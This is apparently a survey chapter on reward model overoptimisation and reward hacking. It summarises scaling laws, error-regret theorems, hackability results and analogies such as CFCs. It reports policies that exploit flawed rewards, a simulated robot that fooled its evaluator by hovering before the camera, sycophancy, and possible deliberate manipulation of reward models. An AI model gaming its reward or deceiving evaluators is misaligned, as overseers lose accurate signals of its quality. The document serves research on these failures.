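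The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each of these, using either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and checked the gold model's scores as optimisation proceeded.

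One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a reward model with 12 million parameters chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge". When it chose among 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23. The gold model scored the tornado sentence at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. When the small model chose among 30,000 answers, it picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold score on a single prompt may not fall steadily as the number of answers grows, and the gold model also makes mistakes.

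Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed smooth curves. Gao and colleagues described these in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-*n* sampling and for reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward was approximately

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

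The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means the losses overtake the gain sooner.

Take best-of-*n* with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gain is then *d* − 0.2*d*², which is highest at *d* = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 nats. It returns to zero at *d* = 5, or 25 nats, and any further optimisation leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so one can also work out how many answers each stage requires:

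| KL divergence (nats) | Answers drawn (approx.) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

In this example, six answers provide almost two thirds of the maximum gain, and nobody would draw enough answers to lose all of it. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each training step starts from the policy the previous step produced and the divergence can keep growing. The gain from best-of-*n* disappears at 4 times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with about 7.4 times under the formula for reinforcement learning. This formula cannot be right at the very start, however, because it implies an infinitely steep initial gain.

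Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, or about 6 nats. The formula also predicted the results well when they later ran an experiment with up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats.

Several further experiments showed what moves the curve:

- **Size of the reward model.** Larger reward models reached higher peaks. For both methods β fell smoothly as size increased, while for reinforcement learning α hardly changed.
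- **Amount of data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, whereas four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.
- **Size of the policy.** A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it was better to begin with. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
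- **KL penalty.** Adding a penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the penalised policy scored higher with the reward model it trained against but no higher with the gold model.

The last result limits what one can expect from the standard KL penalty, which kept the policy from moving as far along the curve without improving the curve itself. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. It also covers only this penalty, and other restrictions on the optimiser may behave differently.

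KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the reward model's score nor the true reward. At equal reward model scores, the two methods' results looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true reward.

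Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart. If so, the decline in β with size means that larger reward models stay reliable further from their training data. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the two causes. It also excluded errors from people misjudging answers, because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition. A developer who used these curves to decide when to stop optimising could therefore still reinforce the persuasive wrong answers that Wen and colleagues observed.

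### How far the data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but could not describe the effect with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

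The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. Improving the policy requires both data that distinguish better answers from worse ones and enough allowed divergence to benefit from those data, so increasing one does not help if the other is too small.

The derivation treats optimisation as picking a winner from a random sample. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of all answers suits any given prompt. The starting policy picks among suitable answers without regard to reward. Moving *K* nats away from it can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2*K*). The data impose a separate limit. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt, and the best of *N* draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log *N*) above the average. Together these give the bound

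$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

This bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, provided that the developer chooses the pairs in advance. Aouad and colleagues also describe a procedure in which the developer selects about √(2*M*) answers, compares every pair among them, and favours the best suitable one. For large *M* and *K*, the procedure's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound, even if the judges sometimes choose the worse answer.

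Because of the logarithm, additional data raises the limit on the gain only slowly. If a developer has 100,000 comparisons and 1% of answers suit a given prompt, the data limit the gain to 3.90σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit to 4.07σ, an increase of less than 5%. Doubling the limit to 7.80σ would take about 800 trillion comparisons.

The theory also implies that the KL budget *K* should grow in step with log(*pM*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is a simplified measure of how far comparisons on one prompt help with another. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. In practice nobody knows *p*, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing the first one. The budget can rise by about 0.7 nats when the number of comparisons doubles, and by about 2.3 when it grows tenfold.

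To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues ran an experiment like Gao and colleagues' with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its choices had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data came from 1,000 prompts that users submitted to a chatbot comparison site, with 300 pairs of answers for each prompt. The researchers increased *M* from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then measured the highest gain each reward model achieved with best-of-*n* sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

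For the smallest reward model, the proposed curve, based on √(log *M*), explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the log *M* curve fitted very slightly better than the proposed one. For the two larger reward models without noise, √(log *M*) fitted significantly better than all three alternatives. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence of sharply diminishing returns and somewhat weaker evidence for the exact formula. The fit held even though the gold scores the researchers examined did not follow the normal distribution that the theory assumes.

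The researchers obtained similar results when they reweighted the sampled answers according to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. They did not train a policy or collect human preferences, so neither the formula nor the budget rule has yet been tested under the conditions in which developers would use it.

The theory explains why the gain stops growing better than it explains why the gain then falls. Its ideal reward model gives an average score to any answer it has no evidence about, so excess optimisation neither helps nor harms. A real reward model may badly overrate some unfamiliar answers, and a policy with a large KL budget can move towards them.

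### Training without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), even though DPO needs no separate reward model. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the KL penalty. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

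With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. When the penalty was weak, performance peaked after about a quarter of the training data and then declined. The smallest model began to get worse almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic curve in *d* fitted them about equally well. The result therefore supports the general shape more than that particular formula.

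Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to what the comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, and two judges disagree about which of the first two is better. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy treats those two answers equally. The loss is the same whether the policy gives each of them 50% or gives nearly all its probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three training methods shifted substantial probability onto sequences that were absent from the data.

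A separate reward model's mistaken score on an unfamiliar answer has no effect until the policy produces that answer during training. In direct methods, the implicit reward and the policy are the same network, so a mistake in one immediately changes the other. Penalising long answers changed the course of overoptimisation, but performance still declined as the policy moved away from its starting point.

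### Sudden changes with capability

Developers may not always be able to spot the decline early and stop, even though the curves for language models are smooth. In earlier experiments for *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards by hand for four simulated settings: road traffic, Covid-19 restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the policy network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the setting. In five of the nine cases, larger policies earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and in four of these the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

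In one of the traffic simulations, the policy controlled a car joining a busy highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the policy received a reward for high average speed. Small policies merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway kept moving quickly, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination.

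The highway reward was a particularly bad substitute because it tended to fall when the true reward rose. In most of the other cases the two rose and fell together, often closely, but some larger policies still increased the substitute reward at the expense of the true one. In Riverraid, however, larger policies trained on a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible flew more skilfully, and most of them earned more points in the game as a result.

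These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy did not overoptimise more. But they compared only two sizes, a factor of five apart, and both policies had already learned to write reasonable answers. Pan and colleagues trained their policies on each task over a much wider range of sizes, so some could carry out strategies that others could not. Even if overoptimisation follows a smooth curve in weaker systems, a stronger system may find a strategy that they could not.

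Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas might no longer hold if a policy became capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, which they considered their own models too weak to do. Manheim and Garrabrant class such manipulation as a separate, adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

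## Why a low average error does not limit the damage

Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can predict people's choices well on average and still overrate the answer that matters, which is the one the optimiser picks. The measured cases of overoptimisation fit this description, but they do not show whether a lower average error would have prevented the loss.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, however low, there are realistic training distributions that offer no such guarantee. The paper calls it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has a low error on its training distribution but produces a policy with large regret.

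### Safe and unsafe training data

The definition of safe data, which Lukas Fluri sets out in an online summary of the paper, uses two measurements. Let *R* be the true reward, *R̂* the reward model, and *D*(*s*, *a*) the share of the training distribution that consists of action *a* in situation *s*. For a chatbot, *s* is a prompt and *a* an answer. The average error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\right],$$

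where range *R* is the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards. The regret of a policy π is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)=\frac{\max J_R-J_R(\pi)}{\max J_R-\min J_R},$$

where *J*_R(π) is the total true reward that the policy can expect, with rewards counting less by a factor γ for each step of delay. The best possible policy has a regret of 0 and the worst possible a regret of 1.

Given a tolerated error ε and a regret limit *L*, the training distribution is safe if every policy that maximises any reward model with an average error of at most ε has a regret below *L*. A single reward model that breaks this rule makes the distribution unsafe.

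Reward models in practice learn from comparisons rather than from true scores, but they have the same problem. A small average error guarantees a small loss on many common training objectives, so a reward model can do well on them and still allow serious damage.

The positive theorem holds for any task and any *L* above zero. If the training distribution includes every combination of situation and action, however rarely, then some ε is small enough to make the distribution safe. As the average error over such a distribution approaches zero, the reward model must approach the true reward everywhere, so eventually any policy that is best under the reward model is also good under the true reward.

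A case with a single prompt and true rewards from 0 to 1 shows how small ε must be. Before a policy will choose an answer that is worse than the best one by *L*, the reward model must misjudge the gap between the two answers by at least *L*. The mistake adds least to the average when it falls entirely on the rarest answer. If that answer makes up a share *p* of the data, the mistake adds *pL*, so an average error below *pL* rules it out. For tasks with many situations and steps, the distribution is safe if

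$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{range}\,J_R}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

The right-hand side cannot exceed min *D* · *L*/√2, because (1 − γ) times the range of *J*_R is at most the range of *R*. The bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

The guarantee is unusable in practice because it depends on the rarest combination's share of the data. If that share is one millionth and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007. The requirement is far stricter for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. Even if the data covered all of them equally, the average error would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁷¹, which nobody could achieve or measure.

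### A harmful answer in a rare style

Fluri's summary uses the example of a chatbot that receives dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. The developer trains a reward model to score refusals high and harmful answers low. But a harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one of these styles will be very rare in the training data, so a wrong score for it hardly affects the average error.

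Suppose true rewards range from 0 to 1 and a refusal deserves 1. Harmful answers in one rare style make up 0.1% of the training data and deserve 0. The reward model scores them 1.1 and everything else correctly, so its average error on that data is 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011. But 1.1 is the highest score available, so the optimised policy gives the harmful answer every time, and its regret is 1, the worst possible.

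An ordinary test could miss this. A random sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no answer in the harmful style. In a test with pairs of answers, about 0.2% of the pairs would include such an answer, so the mistake could lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained with different random seeds differed in accuracy by more than that.

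By contrast, a reward model that is off by 0.04 on every answer has an average error 36 times as large. Optimising against it can lose at most 0.08 in true reward, because no answer is badly overrated.

### More bad policies than the data can cover

A developer who knew about the rare style could add examples of it. If there were only two answers, a refusal worth 1 and a harmful answer worth 0, the data would be safe as long as each answer made up more than ε of the examples. In general, the data are unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least *L* and all its behaviour together makes up less than ε of the data. A reward model could then overrate everything that policy does and stay within the tolerated error.

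Adding examples of bad policies cannot make the training data safe if there are too many such policies. Suppose that the tolerated average error is 1% of the reward range and that a hundred policies have a regret of at least *L*, no two of which ever take the same action in the same situation. Each example in the data matches at most one of these policies, so at least one policy matches 1% of the data or less. A reward model could give the maximum reward to everything that policy does and be right about everything else. Each mistake would be at most the full reward range, so the average error would be at most 1%, but the bad policy would tie for best. Adding more examples of that policy would leave a smaller share of the data for the others, so every possible training distribution is unsafe. If the tolerated error were 0.1%, a thousand such policies would have the same effect.

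Fluri and colleagues consider these conditions fairly common, because each rare style of harmful answer can produce its own bad policy. But regret is an average over all prompts. A chatbot that gives harmful answers only to questions about weapons has low regret if few people ask such questions, so it counts as a bad policy only when *L* is small. Regret is also measured on a scale from the best possible result to the worst, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that such scales do not distinguish a merely suboptimal result from a catastrophic one.

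For policies trained without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues also found an exact test of whether a training distribution is safe. Each task has a set of linear inequalities, and a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies all of them. One can calculate these inequalities for a small artificial task, but doing so for a real task would require the true reward, which the developer is trying to learn.

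### Why a KL penalty does not restore the guarantee

The policies above maximise the reward model without a penalty, whereas developers usually add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A theorem shows that, with this penalty too, a small enough average error guarantees that training reduces regret, provided the data cover everything and the starting policy could still improve under the penalised objective with the true reward. The theorem proves only that such an error level exists.

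The negative theorem for RLHF assumes that the comparisons use answers from the starting policy. That policy must give every possible answer some probability, as language models ordinarily do, and for every prompt there must be at least one bad answer that it is sufficiently unlikely to give. An answer is bad if its true reward is below (1 − *L*) times the highest available for that prompt plus *L* times the lowest. If the rewards for a prompt range from 0 to 1 and *L* = 0.8, any answer worth less than 0.2 is bad. Under these conditions, a reward model can predict people's choices to within the tolerated error while the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a regret of at least *L*.

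The exponential factor in the exact solution of the penalised objective shows why. Suppose that the penalty weight τ is 0.1, that one answer is harmful and worth 0, and that all the others are worth 1 and receive the right score:

| Harmful answer's starting probability | Its score | Average error | Its probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.0011 | 0.27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 | 96% |
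| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.69 | 0.0000027 | 96% |

In the first row, the penalty keeps the harmful answer rare, even though the reward model makes the same mistake as before. A score of 2 overcomes the penalty and less than doubles the average error. In the last row, the harmful answer is a thousand times rarer but needs only a slightly higher score to reach the same final probability, because the required score grows with the logarithm of the rarity. The average error, however, falls almost in proportion to the answer's starting probability. So the less likely the starting policy is to give a harmful answer, the smaller the average error that can make the trained policy give it.

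Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet the condition, because a language model puts most of its probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers. Most answers to any prompt, including bad ones, are therefore very unlikely.

### How much a worst case proves

The proofs concern whether a harmful reward model could fit the data, not how often training would produce one. In the rare-style example, the reward model has to recognise harmful answers in every style but one. Neural networks don't usually learn each case separately, so a reward model that has learned to mark down bomb-making instructions in twenty languages will probably do so in a twenty-first.

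However, optimisation could exploit any of many mistakes. If each of a thousand rare styles had an independent 0.1% chance of being overrated, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. These numbers are illustrative, since real errors are related and nobody knows their true rates. The evidence is better for milder faults, such as the overrating of lists in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues.

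The theorems also assume that the policy reaches the optimum. In practice, if the starting policy gives an answer once in a trillion attempts, it will probably never produce that answer during training, unless training on other answers first makes it more likely. The proofs account for the possibility that the developer misses a rare error, but not for the possibility that the optimiser misses it too.

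The main limitation, which Lukas Fluri acknowledges in the summary, is that these results describe worst cases. Deep learning often does better than the worst case, and Fluri expects the same of reward learning. Fluri leaves open how far these worst cases explain the failures seen in practice, and calls the results "weak evidence" that current alignment methods are not mature enough for high-stakes uses. Fluri also suggests that the results may help explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a chatbot to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. The theorems are compatible with that explanation but do not test it.

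Experiments suggest that a reward model's average accuracy only partly predicts the regret of policies optimised against it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, with this regret. The two were related, but regret varied considerably among reward models of similar accuracy. The relationship was generally stronger for best-of-*n* sampling than for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

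According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), more accurate reward models are usually less open to reward hacking, but accuracy alone is not enough. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give almost the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce, which makes training very slow.

### Rewards that are safe to optimise without limit

A developer might hope to avoid these problems with a reward that is simpler than the true one but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

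$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and a policy that improves on one can never get worse on the other.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this reward is unhackable, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another is worth at least as much to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

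A reward that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the values. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward is hackable, because it is higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the safe simplifications fail once the robot can randomize its actions. Under the reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom, a robot that has a 10% chance of cleaning the attic each day and otherwise does nothing earns an average of 0.1 a day. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day earns 0, even though the owner would much prefer it.

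Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If policies can give any probability to each action, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is that a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where *F*^π(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, with later steps counting for less. Unless two reward functions amount to the same ranking, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. If policies can vary continuously, one of them makes that change. Considering only policies that are close to the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, does not help, because both groups still allow small changes in every direction.

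The result is different for a finite list of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment. For any true reward, there is a different reward that is unhackable and still distinguishes some policies from others. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a small gap in this theorem by requiring that the policies' frequencies, seen as points in space, do not all lie on one line.

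Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is "arguably too strict", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive". The definition counts any disagreement between two rewards, however small and in either direction. For example, a reward for washing dishes can count as hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution. A reward model that is off by no more than 0.04 on any answer could also be hackable, though optimising it would lower the true reward only slightly. Hackability therefore means only that the true reward could fall, not how far, which is the subject of Fluri and colleagues' results.

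Almost any reward learned from a finite set of comparisons will differ from the true reward somewhere, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They suggest treating them as "auxiliaries to policy learning" rather than as specifications to optimise. A developer would use the learned reward to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it. The reward model has a smaller role here than in the plan of Leike and colleagues, where it represents what the user wants. The validation also needs another source of judgement, because the same reward model would again score the harmful answer in the rare style at 1.1.

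## The comparison with unintended side effects of human action

People have often made things that passed every test they thought of, then caused harm in conditions nobody had tested. A reward model that scores ordinary answers correctly but gets a rare one disastrously wrong seems similar, and several works on AI safety make the comparison. It explains well how such an error goes unnoticed, but is less apt for what happens next, because people usually recognise an unintended harm when they see it, while a faulty reward model may keep giving it a high score.

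### Why actions have unexpected results

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave an early systematic account of unintended consequences in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He starts with two causes, ignorance and error. Nobody can find out everything that bears on a decision, and looking takes time that people may need for something else. People also misread situations, often because they repeat what worked before out of habit, without checking whether circumstances have changed.

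Sometimes people want the direct result of an action so badly that they don't think about its other consequences, which Merton calls the "imperious immediacy of interest". Strong values can have the same effect. Merton's example is the argument that Protestants worked hard and lived frugally because their faith required it, and so built up the wealth that later eroded their austerity. Finally, a public prediction can make itself false by changing people's behaviour. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, and Merton suggests that the prediction encouraged them to organise, which helped to keep it from coming true.

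Much of this also applies to reward learning. Developers can collect only a limited number of comparisons, and the reward model scores new answers using whatever patterns predicted people's choices among the old ones. Raters who have a few minutes per question focus on the answer itself rather than its possible consequences.

### A gas that passed its tests

Household refrigerators of the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people when they leaked, and some could also burn. In 1928 the engineer Thomas Midgley Jr. and colleagues at General Motors looked for a replacement and chose dichlorodifluoromethane, one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). It did not burn, and animals could breathe it without apparent harm. Midgley demonstrated both properties at a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a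 candle with it. Manufacturers put CFCs into refrigerators and air conditioners, and later into spray cans and foam.

The tests gave the right answers to the questions they asked. CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle:

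$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \to ClO + O_2}, \qquad \mathrm{ClO + O \to Cl + O_2}.$$

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise reach the ground and cause skin cancer.

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected a CFC all along a voyage through the Atlantic, but he reported in 1973 that it presented no conceivable hazard. In 1974, 46 years after Midgley's work, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. British researchers reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, and it took effect in 1989. By then the atmosphere held CFCs that would last for decades.

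Each part of the story has a counterpart in a reward model that scores well wherever its developer checks it:

| Chlorofluorocarbons | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Good results in tests for poison and fire | High accuracy on comparisons like the training data |
| The stratosphere, where nobody had looked | Answers that are absent from the training distribution or very rare in it |
| Inertness, which made the gas safe indoors and carried it to the ozone layer | A cue that accompanies quality in familiar answers but not in unfamiliar ones |
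| Mass production | Optimisation that makes the overrated answer common |
| Discovery of the harm decades later | Discovery after release, if at all |

Midgley's team chose the gas for its inertness, the property that later caused the damage, so the harm was not just bad luck. A reward model's preference for longer answers can cause harm in the same way.

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o followed a similar course over days instead of decades, but OpenAI could restore the previous version, while nobody could remove the CFCs already in the air. Being unable to reverse the damage is part of what makes an error catastrophic rather than just harmful.

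### The comparison in writing on AI

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) compares the unintended effects of machine learning to those of efforts to modernise the world, in which "well-intentioned scientists and engineers inadvertently increased pollution", which neither they nor their supporters wanted. In its machine learning example, online platforms maximised clicks as a substitute for users' enjoyment and left many users addicted and worse off.

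Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, instead borrow a term from economics. They describe avoiding side effects as a substitute for what people really care about, "avoiding negative externalities", which are harms to people outside a transaction. Like Merton, they note that a side effect need not be bad. They still expect most to be harmful, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, and a random change is more likely to spoil that arrangement than improve it.

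*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses CFCs as a precedent for harm to people who had no part in making or selling a product. The AI counterpart it gives is the industry's environmental footprint, including emissions from data centres. This comparison treats AI as a product and doesn't bear on what happens inside a reward function.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

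Amodei and colleagues describe a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room contains too many breakable things to list.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) made the stronger claim that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can change "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. The extremes arise when the system can score slightly higher on its objective by giving up something the objective leaves out. A system that was merely indifferent to the other variables could just as well leave them where they were.

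*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this as a theorem. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The AI's objective includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure. Suppose that the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and that the system changes the members of each pair equally:

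| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The trade at first raises the true value by a quarter, but the true value eventually falls below its starting point. In the last step, the system gives up the remaining 2 units of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 in the objective.

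Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could reduce one of them further and use the freed resources to raise the objective.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which this is ruinous. The first is that, for any given level of true value, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the one before, given some technical assumptions. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both conditions hold, continuing to optimise any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the true value below any given level, whatever algorithm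 is used.

The lowest level the omitted attribute can reach therefore determines how large the loss can get. On the website that level is zero, so the loss is at most 14.14. Suppose instead that there are two attributes, that each unit added to one is taken from the other, and that an amount *s* of either is worth 1 − e^(−*s*). Both start at zero, and the objective mentions only the first. Moving 1 unit from the second to the first lowers the total value from 0 to −1.1, moving 3 lowers it to −18, and moving 10 lowers it to about −22,000. If the second attribute could not fall below −1, the total value could not fall below −1.1.

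Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two solutions. If the system can keep every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain, but it would then have to protect many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can revise the objective as the world changes, always including the attributes that currently matter most to them. In the model, this guarantees improvement as long as those attributes still matter more than the rest, the system wastes no resources, and it does not change the world faster than people can respond. The last condition failed with CFCs, whose use spread much faster than people's understanding of them. If the system may waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

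Learning a reward from people does not remove the problem. DeepMind (2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but fooled its human evaluator by hovering between the object and the camera. A learned reward can even be worse than a written one that omits some attributes. Optimizing the objective in the theorem sacrifices the omitted attributes only when that brings a gain elsewhere. But if an attribute never varies in the comparisons, the data do not determine its weight in a reward model, and training may settle on a weight that rewards the policy for doing harm.

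### Treating the stated reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a system should treat its reward as unreliable in situations the designer did not consider. In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot behaves correctly when Alice tests it on maps with dirt and grass. Later it encounters lava, which the reward does not penalise, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into it.

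The remedy is to treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. Each reward function is a set of weights on features of the terrain. Let *w̃* be the stated weights, *w** the intended ones and *M̃* the map that Alice had in mind. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour on that map:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

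Here ξ is a path the robot would take on *M̃* under the stated weights, φ(ξ) describes the terrain along it, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probable intended weights from the stated ones. The map contains no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The stated reward therefore gives no evidence about the intended weight on lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before.

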